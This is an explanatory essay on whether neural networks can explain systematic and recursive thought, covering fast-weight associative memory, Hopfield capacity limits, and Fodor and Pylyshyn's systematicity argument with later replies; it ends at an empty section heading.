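# The systematicity and recursion objection to neural network models of thought, and the answer from fast associative memory

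## Neural networks, symbols and associative memory

The sentence "Bill was annoyed that John disliked Mary" contains a smaller sentence, "John disliked Mary". Hinton (1988) used this example in *Representing part-whole hierarchies in connectionist networks* to point out that understanding the part takes the same kind of knowledge as understanding the whole. A listener has to work out who felt what about whom, once for Bill and once for John. If this knowledge lies in the connections among one set of neurons, the problem is how that set could handle both the whole sentence and the clause inside it.

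Researchers have long disputed connectionism, the view that networks of simple neuron-like elements can explain thought. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that such networks cannot explain why anyone who can think that John disliked Mary can also think that Mary disliked John. A related objection is that a network can reuse its knowledge on an embedded clause only by storing a copy of the activity it had reached in the outer sentence, and brains do not appear to store such copies. Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut suggested in 1987 that rapidly changing connection strengths, or fast weights, could hold the state of the unfinished outer sentence instead.

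### Units, weights and activity vectors

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in awarding the physics prize to John Hopfield and Hinton, described an artificial neural network as a large collection of nodes with weighted couplings between them. The nodes are usually called units. Each unit has a numerical activity level, and each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. A unit's new activity depends on a sum, found by multiplying the activity of each unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection between them and adding the products. In the model from *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982), the unit switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold and off if it falls short. For example, suppose a unit has incoming weights of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4, and only the units behind the 0.8 and the −0.4 are on.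 The sum is 0.4, so with a threshold of zero the unit switches on.

An activity vector is the list of activity levels of a group of units at one moment. A group of 1,000 units has an activity vector of 1,000 numbers.

Sentences arrive one word at a time, so a network that reads them needs some way to carry information forward. A recurrent network does this by feeding its activity vector back into itself. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, give the conventional rule, which in slightly different letters reads

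h(t) = f( W h(t−1) + C x(t) ).

Here x(t) is a vector that stands for the current word, h(t−1) is the activity vector from the previous word, W is the table of weights among the units, C is the table of weights from the input, and f is a fixed function that keeps the numbers in range. Training adjusts W and C over many examples until they hold long-term knowledge, such as that the noun before "disliked" names the person with the feeling. These weights are called slow weights. They stay fixed once training ends, and as Irie and Gershman stress, the activity vector is then the only thing in the network that changes from word to word.

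After the network has processed "Bill was annoyed that", everything it has computed about Bill is in the vector h(4). The next word, "John", replaces h(4) with h(5) on the same units, and "disliked" and "Mary" each replace the vector again. The vector h(4) is the interrupted state, the point in the outer sentence that the network must return to when the embedded clause ends.

### Local and distributed representation

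How much trouble this causes depends on how the units represent things. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit, so one unit stands for John and another for Mary. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes the alternative, a distributed representation, in which each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns for many entities.

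Local representation is easier to understand, and the units for John and Mary can both be active at once without confusion. But it wastes units, since only a tiny fraction of all possible objects are present at any one time, and it doesn't help the network generalize to new cases. Hinton and colleagues use the example of learning that chimpanzees like onions. If chimpanzees have their own unit, changing its weights doesn't affect the unit for gorillas. But if the two animals have similar patterns over the same units, a change that links onions to the chimpanzee pattern automatically links them, more weakly, to the gorilla pattern.

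The drawback is that one group of units can hold only one pattern at a time. The proposed remedy for simple facts is a separate group for each role. A pattern for chimpanzees goes in the "agent" group and a pattern for onions in the "patient" group, and the location of each pattern records which item fills which role. This record is called a binding. The method works for "John disliked Mary" but less well for the sentence about Bill, because what annoys him is a whole proposition with its own agent and patient. To represent that proposition in full, the network needs the agent group for John, but Bill's pattern already occupies it. A second set of groups could represent the inner clause, but its connections would have to duplicate all the knowledge about agents and patients stored in the first set's connections.

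### Pointers, procedure calls and the stack

An ordinary computer handles this easily by using pointers. Its memory is a long row of numbered locations, and the number of a location is its address. A program can store a fact as a record, which is a fixed set of fields, and a field can contain a pointer, which is the address of another record. The sentence about Bill then takes two records (in practice the names would be pointers too).

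| Address | Relation | Who has the feeling | About what or whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | annoyed | Bill | see address 740 |
| 740 | disliked | John | Mary |

The number 740 takes up no more room than a name, yet it gives access to an entire proposition. For Hinton, a symbol is essentially a small representation of an object that provides a path to a fuller one. Because symbols are small, a record can contain several of them and still be no larger than the records they lead to, so structures can nest to any depth. The address is normally arbitrary, so the digits 740 don't indicate that the record concerns dislike. Hinton also notes the limitation that a conventional machine can follow only one pointer at a time.

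A computer uses pointers to store a nested structure, but to build one it also needs procedure calls. For example, a procedure (a named block of instructions) might read a clause and fill in a record for it. It starts on the sentence and enters "annoyed" and "Bill". At the word "that" it finds another clause instead of a simple item, so it calls itself. Before starting the procedure again from the top, the computer saves the values worked out so far (annoyed, Bill, third field still empty) and the place in the instructions where it should resume. It puts these on the stack, a region of memory in which the last item in is the first out.

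The new run begins with blank fields. It reads "John disliked Mary", builds the record at address 740 and finishes. The machine then takes the top item off the stack, which restores the caller's state exactly, and the original run writes 740 into its empty field. Recursion is applying a procedure to part of the thing it is already being applied to, then returning to the whole. If Mary's clause had contained another clause, the only change would have been one more item on the stack.

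Recursion is easy for a conventional computer because it needs only one copy of the instructions, whatever the depth, and has plenty of blank memory, separate from the processor, where it can store literal copies of half-finished states. A recurrent network also has a single copy of its knowledge, in the weights W and C, but it has no blank memory. The same units hold the state and do the computation, so, as Hinton observes, the earlier pattern cannot simply stay active while the network forms the next one.

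### Storing one vector under another

A network can also keep a pattern by letting it vanish and rebuilding it later. An associative memory works this way. It stores many patterns in the same connections, and a cue brings one of them back. Hopfield gives the example of a bibliographic reference, where the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should be enough to recover the authors, journal, volume and page without a memory address. Hinton and colleagues stress that this is very different from a filing cabinet. Inactive patterns do not exist anywhere, and one cannot point to the place where a particular memory sits, because every weight helps to store many patterns.

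The simplest version needs only multiplication and addition. Call the cue the key, k, and the pattern to recover the value, v. Both are vectors. Their outer product, written v kᵀ (v times k-transposed), is the matrix made by multiplying every component of v by every component of k. To store the pair, add this matrix to the memory matrix M. To recall, multiply M by the key:

M k = (v kᵀ) k = v (kᵀ k).

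The quantity kᵀk is the scalar product of the key with itself, which is the sum of its squared components. If the key has length one, kᵀk equals 1 and the result is v. Irie and Gershman trace this scheme to work by Teuvo Kohonen and others in the 1960s and early 1970s. It appeals to people who model brains because the change in each weight depends only on the activity of the two units it connects. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed such a rule for real neurons in 1949.

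For the sentence about Bill, v would be the activity vector at "that", and k would be a pattern that is available again after the clause ends.

The same matrix can also store two pairs. Suppose the keys are k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.5, 0.866), which each have length one and have a scalar product of 0.5. The values are v₁ = (4, 0, 2) and v₂ = (0, 6, 2). The outer product for k₁ and v₁ has the rows (4, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the one for k₂ and v₂ has the rows (0, 0), (3, 5.196) and (1, 1.732). Their sum is the memory matrix, with rows (4, 0), (3, 5.196) and (3, 1.732). Multiplying it by k₁ gives (4, 3, 3).

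The stored value was (4, 0, 2). The surplus, (0, 3, 1), is exactly half of v₂, and the half is the scalar product of the keys:

M k₁ = v₁ (k₁ᵀk₁) + v₂ (k₂ᵀk₁) = v₁ + 0.5 v₂.

This error is called interference. When the matrix stores several pairs, every other value is added to the answer in proportion to the overlap between its key and the cue. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, call the wanted part the signal and the rest the noise. The noise disappears only if the keys are orthogonal, meaning that the scalar product of any two is zero.

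Units with thresholds can remove some interference. If every component of the values is +1 or −1, then v₁ + 0.5 v₂ has the same sign as v₁ in every component, so units that output only the sign of their input return v₁ without error. Hopfield's network uses this effect. Each pattern serves as its own key, and the units update repeatedly until their activity settles. In his simulations with 30 units and five stored patterns, a starting state with up to five wrong units settled into the nearest stored pattern more than 90% of the time.

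### How much the weights can hold

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) point out in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that at most d keys with d components can be mutually orthogonal, so a purely linear memory makes errors once it holds more than d pairs. Random keys interfere with one another well before that. Zhong and colleagues calculate that the ratio of noise to signal, measured by squared length, is about the number of stored pairs divided by d. With 100 pairs and 1,000 components, the ratio is a tenth, so the noise vector is about a third as long as the signal.

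*Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (Ba, Hinton and colleagues, 2016) gives an upper limit on the number of patterns a memory can store when the patterns serve as their own keys. A network of N units has N² weights, and N vectors of N real numbers each also contain N² numbers, so one cannot expect the weights to store more than N such vectors.

Hopfield's outer-product rule stores far fewer patterns than the theoretical maximum. He found that a network of N units could store about 0.15N binary patterns before errors in recall became severe, or about 150 for 1,000 units. With 100 units, five patterns were almost always stable. With 15 patterns, about half settled into states with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended up in quite different states. *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) reports that later analysis refined the limit to 0.138N for very large networks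 when small errors are allowed. If recall must be perfect, the limit falls to about N/(2 log N), or some 72 patterns for 1,000 units, according to *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (2026). Better storage rules exist, and *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) gives a theoretical limit of 2N for binary patterns. Ba and colleagues still preferred the outer-product rule because it stores a pattern in one step.

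Hopfield wrote that when a network stores too many patterns, all its memories become irretrievable unless it has some way to forget. He tried limiting each weight to whole numbers from −3 to 3, and found that recent patterns remained recallable while old ones dropped out. For a temporary memory, losing old patterns is closer to a convenience than a defect.

The much larger capacities reported in the literature rest on an easier test. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, require only that the right answer score higher than every other entry on a fixed list. Their formula, proved for large d, implies that a plain sum of outer products with d = 1,000 can handle about 13,000 pairs under this test. The test suits looking up a known word, but not recovering the interrupted state. That state may be a vector the network has never produced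 before and is on no list, so the network has to rebuild the vector itself.

Even modest estimates of associative memory's capacity compare well with what activity can hold. An activity vector over 1,000 units holds 1,000 numbers, which Bill's half-finished sentence must share with John and Mary if the vector has to carry both. The same units have a million connections among them. A sentence with a clause inside a clause leaves only two interrupted states to save, and the simplest rule can store 70 to 150 patterns, so capacity is unlikely to be the obstacle.

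Similarity between stored patterns could cause interference. The capacity figures assume random patterns, which overlap very little when there are many units. But the states of one network partway through two clauses of the same form may not be random with respect to each other. If their scalar product is 0.5, as in the worked example, storing two items is enough to cause interference, however many units the network has.

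## Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity

Saving Bill's half of the sentence would help little if the network could not represent who disliked whom in the other half. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that connectionist networks represent such facts in the wrong way. They preferred what they called a Classical architecture, in which the mind manipulates structured symbols using rules that depend on their structure.

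1. People who can think one thought can also think its structural relatives. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John.
2. Thinking a thought requires a mental state that represents what the thought is about.
3. The best explanation of the link between the two abilities is that the two representations contain the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
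4. Connectionist theories recognize only causal links between representations, which have no parts of this kind. As far as such a theory goes, a mind could have either ability without the other.
5. Connectionism therefore does not explain the link, if it is a theory of thought.
6. A network could instead carry out the operations of a Classical machine. The Classical machine would then explain the link, and the network would explain only how the brain runs the machine.
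7. So connectionism either fails to explain the link or merely implements a Classical architecture.

### Symbols with parts

Connectionists and Classicists agree that the mind contains representations, but disagree about how these relate to one another. In a connectionist theory, as Fodor and Pylyshyn describe it, representations are related only in that one can cause another. In a Classical theory, one representation can also be part of another. The meaning of the whole then depends on what the parts mean and how they fit together, and a mental process can apply to every representation of a given form, whatever its content.

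They illustrate this with two small machines that both infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape and has a single rule, which is to write P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears. The rule works for any P and Q, however long. The connectionist machine has one node (a unit or group of units that represents something) for "A and B" and another for A, and the first excites the second. The expression "A and B" on the tape contains the expression "A", but the node for "A and B" contains nothing that means A. Although the node's label contains "A", only the reader uses the label, and shuffling all the labels wouldn't change how the machine runs.

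Distributed representation does not change this by itself. The parts of a pattern over many units are the activity levels of single units, which may represent nothing on their own. Even when each unit stands for a feature, such as having a handle in the pattern for a cup, Fodor and Pylyshyn deny that the feature is part of the pattern in the way the word "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary". The feature is more like being unmarried, which belongs to the definition of a bachelor even though the word "unmarried" does not occur inside the word "bachelor".

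Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had tried many times to build structured representations in networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. This describes the field fairly, but it is weaker as an objection to the argument, because Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can have structured representations. They doubt that a theory of thought based on such a network would still be distinctively connectionist.

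### Productivity and expandable memory

The oldest argument for symbols with parts appeals to productivity, the capacity to form unboundedly many thoughts or sentences if we ignore limits of memory and time. Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, gives the example of repeatedly adding "it's not the case that" to the front of "John loves Mary". The sentence stays grammatical however many times the phrase is added. A finite mind can master an unbounded set of sentences only if it builds them from a finite stock of parts.

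A person understands only a finite number of sentences in a lifetime. Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this limit to memory and attention, not to people's knowledge of their language. As evidence, they point out that people often do better when they have more time, more motivation, or pencil and paper. Knowledge of addition likewise covers sums too long for anyone to finish.

This way of thinking requires a system's knowledge to be separate from its working memory. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, keeps its instructions in a fixed table and uses a tape for reading and writing. A machine that adds numbers column by column needs more tape for longer numbers, but its instructions stay the same. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a network cannot grow this way, because adding units means adding connections, which changes how the units influence one another and therefore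 what the network computes. For example, a fully connected network that grows from 1,000 units to 1,100 gains 210,000 connections, each of which needs a weight.

The argument is sound for a network that has fixed weights and keeps its temporary information in activity. It is less clear that the argument counts against networks as models of people, because a brain does not gain neurons in the middle of a sentence either. People can extend their memory with pencil and paper, but these lie outside the head, and a network that could write and read notes would benefit from them too. Separating knowledge from temporary storage is still useful, because the same knowledge can then work with different amounts of stored material. A network with fast weights partly achieves this separation, since its slow weights can stay the same while the temporary store fills up, although the store has a fixed size.

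Connectionists could also reject the idealization. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who led the main connectionist research group, did so in 1986, citing people's difficulty with centre-embedded sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this a poor reason, but they chose not to make their argument depend on refuting it. They set productivity aside and argued from systematicity, a property that even a mind with a small, fixed limit on its thoughts could have.

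### The phrase book

Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine someone who learns English by memorizing an enormous phrase book. Because each entry is independent of the rest, the learner might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers who can say that John loves the girl, by contrast, can always say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this systematicity, and a longer phrase book would not produce it.

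The phrase book is a reasonable model of vocabulary, since a person can learn the word "cat" and never learn "deciduous conifer". Systematicity is a property of the grammar. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, "loves" is a transitive verb, and a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, then four sentences follow at once:

- John loves the girl.
- The girl loves John.
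- John loves John.
- The girl loves the girl.

A speaker who has this rule and these words cannot have one of the four without the others.

Aizawa traces the idea to earlier work in linguistics on how speakers handle sentences they have never encountered. Suppose a child can already form all four sentences with "loves" and two names. After hearing "John likes Mary", the child can also form four sentences with "likes". Learning the passive then doubles the total from eight to 16. This growth is better evidence for the claim than the intuition about John and the girl, because anyone can observe it in a learner.

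*Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* states the premise that extends the argument from language to thought: language serves to express thought, so to understand a sentence is to grasp the thought it conveys. If everyone who understands one sentence also understands the other, then everyone who can think the one thought can think the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the two mental representations, like the two sentences, consist of the same parts.

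Antoni Gomila, David Travieso and Lorena Lobo have proposed an explanation in which thought gets its systematicity from language. Aizawa replies that the number of possible sentences grows rapidly as vocabulary grows. If thoughts had no parts to combine, it is hard to see how a speaker could have a thought ready for each new sentence. This reply is persuasive for people who already speak, but it leaves open how much of this structure their thoughts had before they learned to speak.

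Aizawa also separates two facts that the John example combines. The ability to think one thought depends on the ability to think the other, and the two thoughts concern the same individuals and relation. Suppose a mind had four unstructured symbols, ♦, ♥, ♣ and ♠, which meant respectively that John loves John, John loves Mary, Mary loves John, and Mary loves Mary. This mind could think all four thoughts, but if it lost ♥, nothing about ♥ would explain why it should lose ♣ as well. In a mind that builds the thoughts from JOHN, LOVES and MARY, losing any of these parts would remove both thoughts, and the shared parts also explain why the two thoughts are about the same people.

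### Compositionality and inference

Shared words do not guarantee related meanings. Knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket" when it means that he died. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore add a principle of compositionality, under which a word makes approximately the same contribution to the meaning of every expression it occurs in, to the extent that the language is systematic. Without this principle, "loves" might mean one thing in "John loves the girl" and another in "the girl loves John", and understanding one sentence would not help with the other.

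The principle also helps explain why certain inferences work. A brown cow is brown and is a cow because "brown" means the same next to "cow" as it does alone, and the same goes for red squares and child prodigies. In another of Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples, turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" meant something slightly different for each pair, the conclusion would not follow. Similar meanings are not enough unless someone can specify a kind of similarity that guarantees the conclusion.

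Inferential coherence is the same idea applied to reasoning. People who infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" also infer it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store". A Classical machine draws both inferences with one rule that detaches part of a conjunction. In a network with a separate node for each conjunction, each inference needs its own link, and the network could easily have the first link without the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that the architecture would allow a mind that drew such inferences only from premises it acquired on Tuesdays.

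Fodor and Pylyshyn regard these arguments as variations on a single argument. A Classical theory generates its representations from parts and rules, so related representations come as a family. A connectionist theory, as they see it, only lists its representations, and a list can include one representation without the others related to it.

### Features such as "John-agent"

Hinton had proposed a way to represent who does what without symbols that contain other symbols. A network could have features that each combine an identity with a role, such as "John-agent" for John as the one who acts. It would then represent "John loves Mary" by activating the set of features John-agent, loves and Mary-patient. Fodor and Pylyshyn regarded the use of separate groups of units for agents and patients as much the same proposal.

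Their first objection concerns thoughts with two clauses. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" activates the same six features, because Mary-patient does not indicate whether Mary is loved or hated. More specific features, such as one for being the agent of a loving of Mary, would separate the two thoughts, but the network would then need about as many features as the language has sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite George Miller's estimate that there are about as many well-formed twenty-word English sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. Even the more specific features would not distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary".

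Fodor and Pylyshyn make the objection from systematicity in a footnote. If John-agent and John-patient are basic features, they are no more related to each other than either is to the feature of having a handle. They have no common part, although the theorist's names for them both contain "John". A mind could therefore have John-agent but lack John-patient, and it could then think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. The theory doesn't explain why such minds do not exist.

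The footnote's objection is strongest when each feature is a single unit. If a pattern of activity represents John instead, a designer can use the same pattern in the agent group and the patient group, so that the two representations of John have something in common. But the groups have separate outgoing connections, so what the network learns about John as an agent does not automatically carry over to John as a patient. The two patterns also match only if the designer or the training makes them match.

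### How systematic is thought?

Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, denies that language is systematic, which Fodor and Pylyshyn treat as a fact that no one can plausibly deny. On the usual understanding, he argues, a language is systematic if wherever one word fits into a sentence, other words of the same kind do too. English often breaks this rule. People say "John put his gear down" but not "John put his gear", and "John stowed his gear" but not "John stowed his gear down". "Alice showed Martha the book" is good English and "Alice described Martha the book" is not, which Johnson explains by where the stress falls in the two verbs. Even in the favourite example of systematicity, "he loves her", swapping the pronouns gives the ungrammatical "her loves he".

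One could try to defend systematicity by dividing words into smaller kinds until all the words in each kind behave alike. Johnson answers this using the verbs "boil", "eat" and "cook".

| Verb | "Mary ___ the meat" | "The meat ___" | "Mary ___" |
|---|---|---|---|
| boiled | yes | yes | no |
| ate | yes | no | yes |
| cooked | yes | yes | yes |

The odd readings, on which Mary herself boils or the meat does the eating, do not count. Linguists explain the pattern with two overlapping kinds of verb. "Boil" and "cook" can mean causing a change, and "eat" and "cook" can drop their object. Three separate kinds would fit the table equally well but would not explain why "cook" resembles each of the others. Defining a kind as a set of words that behave alike would make every language systematic by definition, which makes the claim of systematicity trivially true.

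These examples count more against the claim about language than against the claim about thought. They concern which strings of words are grammatical, and a person may be able to think something even when the most direct sentence for it is ungrammatical. Johnson himself notes that "the child seems sleeping" has a clear meaning even though it is ungrammatical. Someone who cannot say "Alice described Martha the book" can still think that Alice described the book to Martha.

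But if grammar is a poor guide to thought, the defenders lose their main evidence. Salje (2019), in *Talking Our Way To Systematicity*, describes the standard approach as inferring the format of thought from patterns in its contents, since introspection cannot reveal the format directly. Johnson finds only two reasons in the literature for believing that thought is systematic, the analogy with language and the feeling that it is obvious, and he trusts neither. As a possible counterexample, he says he can picture a small black box inside a large glass sphere but does not think he can picture the large sphere inside the small box. This counterexample is weak, because a person can still think that the sphere is inside the box, and has to think it in order to judge it impossible.

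The defenders' best answer is that the argument needs much less than perfect systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that it is uncertain how systematic natural languages are. Fodor had remarked in 1987 that "just a little systematicity of thought" would be enough to cause trouble, because the rival theories allow for thought with no systematicity. Aizawa accordingly restates the challenge as explaining why thought is as systematic as it is. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, also defends the challenge by clarifying the claim that thought is systematic, and holds that the clarified claim is true.

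This answer works against Johnson's examples and preserves a more modest version of the first premise. But if thought is only partly systematic, a good theory must explain the gaps as well as the pattern, and a Classical architecture has no obvious advantage in explaining the gaps.

Johnson also considers a network that learns to accept "John shot Sue", "Sue shot John" and "John loves Sue" but rejects "Sue loves John". The network has not learned English, but Johnson argues that one could say it has learned a perfectly systematic language in which "John" and "Sue" belong to different kinds. Its only mistake would then be an ordinary error about which words go together. This seems right, but a theory of the mind should still explain why human learners reliably treat names as one kind, whether the names come before or after the verb.

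Animals would provide a test that does not depend on language. Fodor and Pylyshyn predict that an animal able to represent one thing as standing in a relation to another can generally represent the reverse. They suggest it would be strange to find an animal that could learn to choose a picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose one in which the triangle is larger. They allow exceptions for stimuli with special ecological importance, such as the shape of a predator or the song of the animal's own species, which the animal may perceive as an unstructured whole.

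Fodor and Pylyshyn call this an empirical question on which they are "prepared to bet", but they cite no experiments. The test they describe is also too easy, because an animal could pass both times by learning each choice separately, as a phrase-book learner would. It would be stronger evidence if an animal trained on one arrangement could handle the reverse without further training.

In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a similar principle about thought, the generality constraint. It implies that someone who can think that John is happy, and has the ideas of Harry and sadness, can also think that Harry is happy and that John is sad. *Varieties of the generality constraint* argues that philosophers run into problems when they invoke this principle, or systematicity, without saying which interpretation they mean. The interpretation matters especially for animals, since an animal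 might recombine ideas freely within one domain, such as the relative sizes of shapes, but not at all across domains. Whether its mind counts as systematic would then depend on the definition.

### What would count as an explanation

A connectionist could accept all this and build networks that represent "the girl loves John" whenever they represent "John loves the girl". Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that this is possible, but reply that a theory can't just stipulate systematicity. It must also describe a mechanism that enforces it, so that nature produces only systematic minds. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin developed this point in a 1990 answer to the connectionist Paul Smolensky, which Aizawa quotes. They argued that a designer can wire a network to represent aRb if and only if it represents bRa, but could equally use the same architecture to tie aRb to an unrelated fact, zSq. Since the architecture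 permits both, it doesn't explain why real minds show only the first pattern.

Training does not remove the difficulty. A network that learns from many sentences and then handles every reversal correctly shows that networks can be systematic. But if different sentences would have left the same network with gaps, its success depended on which sentences it saw, whereas people grow up hearing very different sentences and all end up systematic. Phillips (2007), reviewing Aizawa's book in *Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments, Studies in Brain and Mind*, takes its main complaint about connectionist replies to be that they demonstrate systematicity when the challenge was to show that it follows from the theory.

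Aizawa illustrates the difference with an example from astronomy. Seen from Earth, the planets occasionally appear to reverse direction. Ptolemy's theory, with the Earth at the centre, could accommodate this by adding a smaller circular motion to each planet's path, but nothing else in the theory required the extra circles. In Copernicus's theory, the Earth and the planets all go round the Sun, and the apparent reversals follow from their changing relative positions. An assumption made only to fit an awkward fact is ad hoc, and Aizawa holds that a good explanation of systematicity should not need one.

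Surprisingly, he concludes that the Classical explanation fails this test too. The reason is easy to see in a grammar that Phillips uses as an illustration:

- Sentence → Subject loves Object
- Subject → John or Mary
- Object → John or Mary

This grammar generates both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Without Mary in its list of subjects, it would still build sentences from parts by rules sensitive to structure, but it could produce the first sentence and not the second. A mind with these rules would be Classical but not systematic. To rule it out, the Classicist has to add that the same names can fill both positions, which looks like the sort of assumption that Fodor and Pylyshyn would not allow a connectionist. *The Systematicity of Cognitive Representations*, a chapter of Aizawa's book, finds that ad hoc hypotheses are the central problem both for Classicism and for Pure Atomism,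 a rival view on which mental representations have no internal structure.

Matthews (1997), in *Can Connectionists Explain Systematicity?*, called the Classical explanation "little more than a promissory note" that its supporters have no idea how to redeem. He thought Smolensky's connectionist explanation also failed, but was cautiously optimistic that a better one would come.

A defender of the Classical view can reply that the extra assumption is small and has independent support. A grammar is simpler with one category of noun phrases for both subjects and objects than with two separate lists. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite Steven Pinker's evidence that children never go through a stage of distinguishing the internal structure of noun phrases according to whether they are subjects or objects. The assumption also covers many cases. With 100 names and the verb "loves", there are 4,950 pairs of names,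 each giving two sentences, and a speaker who understands one should understand the other. Someone who holds that representations are unstructured has to stipulate this link for every pair, while a Classical theorist only has to put the names in one category.

This leaves the Classical explanation far ahead of the unstructured list, but it doesn't establish that only a Classical architecture will do. Part of the explanation is now a preference for simple grammars, and a network with a similar preference might also learn to treat all names alike. The fair test for such a network is whether it handles the reversals across a wide range of training histories. Requiring that no possible training produce a gap would set a standard that Classical theories can't meet either. Phillips raises the possibility that Aizawa's standard is at fault, since explanations in astronomy may be a poor guide to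 cognitive science, and suggests looking for a theory in which the two approaches complement each other.

### "Merely" an implementation

A connectionist who accepts the need for structured symbols can build a network that stores and manipulates them. Fodor and Pylyshyn don't object to this, but they think such a network has little to contribute to psychology. They compare it with the electronics of the VAX, a popular computer of the time. Electrical activity runs through almost the whole machine at once, yet most of its programs run one step at a time. Someone who wants to know how a program sorts a list of names can ignore the electronics. In the same way, we would learn from a network that runs a Classical mind how the brain carries out the steps of thought, and from the Classical theory what those steps are.

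Calling a network "merely" an implementation means that it leaves the theory of thought unchanged, with the same representations and rules, not that implementation is easy or uninteresting. Networks are in turn implemented in biochemistry, and ultimately in quantum mechanics, and Fodor and Pylyshyn suggest that a theory of the network may constrain psychology no more than those sciences do. They cite David Touretzky's BoltzCONS, a network that implements stacks and other standard symbol-processing devices, and say that Touretzky clearly regarded it as an implementation in this sense.

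Fodor and Pylyshyn see two other options for connectionists who reject this role. One is to accept structured representations but keep association as the only mental process. Fodor and Pylyshyn reject this option because association depends on how often things have occurred together, not on how the parts of a representation fit together, so the structure would have no effect on mental processes. The other is to give up on a general theory of thought and claim to explain only the processes that amount to statistical inference, which Fodor and Pylyshyn expect to be a modest share.

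It proved hard to tell which models implement a Classical architecture and which offer an alternative to it. Niklasson and van Gelder, in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), noted that quite a few networks had been proposed as answers to the challenge, including models by Smolensky, Jordan Pollack and David Chalmers, and that it was generally unclear whether they succeeded. A network that follows Classical rules exactly is an implementation, but networks that follow such rules only approximately, or that operate on a whole structure without first taking it apart, are harder to classify.

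There is also a reason to resist the word "merely" even for a network that runs Classical rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that people who know the rules perfectly well still fail to understand certain sentences because their mental resources are limited. They also say that behaviour always results from the interaction between symbol processing and the medium that carries it out, and that the relative speed of responses to different inputs is evidence about the underlying process. So on their own account, the division of labour holds for a theory of what people know about their language, but a theory of how they perform needs a theory of the medium. Suppose two systems apply the same rules to embedded clauses. One keeps unfinished clauses on a stack, which returns exact copies, and the other keeps them in an associative memory, which blurs similar items together. The second system should make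 more mistakes when the inner and outer clauses resemble each other, and psychologists can look for that pattern in people.

Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss both recursion and memory, but their question is which thoughts a mind must be able to have if it can have certain others. They don't frame the problem as one of copying activity vectors, or ask where a network stores its unfinished work on an outer clause while it processes an inner one. A network could solve either problem and fail at the other. It might reverse John and the girl correctly in every simple sentence but lose track of Bill as soon as a clause interrupts. Or it might save a perfect copy of its earlier state and return to Bill without error, yet be unable to represent that Mary disliked John.

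## The recursion problem: one network for a sentence and the clause inside it

If a network's knowledge about clauses lies in the weights among one group of units, it can apply that knowledge to a clause only by representing the clause as a pattern of activity in that group. This holds for "John disliked Mary" both as a whole sentence and as part of "Bill was annoyed that John disliked Mary." In the second case, the group already holds the unfinished outer sentence, and the new pattern overwrites it. The objection from recursion is that the network can return to the outer sentence only if it has stored a copy of the old pattern elsewhere, and that brains have no plausible way to make such copies.

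A defender of networks can give the inner clause its own units, show that brains could copy patterns, or recover the earlier pattern without a copy. Hinton's 1988 paper explores all three options, beginning with separate units.

### Separate units for every part

Hinton starts from a network by Rumelhart and McClelland that recognizes printed four-letter words. Units for the strokes that make up letters feed into units for letters, which feed into units for words. The network has a separate unit for H in each of the four positions, and likewise for every other letter, for a total of 104 letter units. Each position also needs its own set of connections to encode what an H looks like.

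This repetition comes from using connections to represent how parts belong to wholes. That relationship involves a part, a whole and the role the part plays. In a computer's record, the role is the field that contains the pointer. A connection joins two units and has nothing equivalent to a field, so one of the units has to stand for both a letter and its position. This lets the network recognize all four letters at once, and identifying the word requires their positions anyway.

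This duplication is tolerable for words, which have few levels and few parts, but not for ordinary scenes. Hinton's example is a room with a picture on the wall that shows another room. When each part has fixed units, parts further down the hierarchy get fewer of them, so the room in the picture would get only a small share. But it can be as detailed as the real room, and recognizing it takes the same knowledge. To represent it fully, the network would need a second copy of all its knowledge about rooms, and a third if the pictured room had a picture of a room on its own wall. Distributed representations let similar objects share units, but they don't remove this difficulty.

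### Capturing a regularity once or working in parallel

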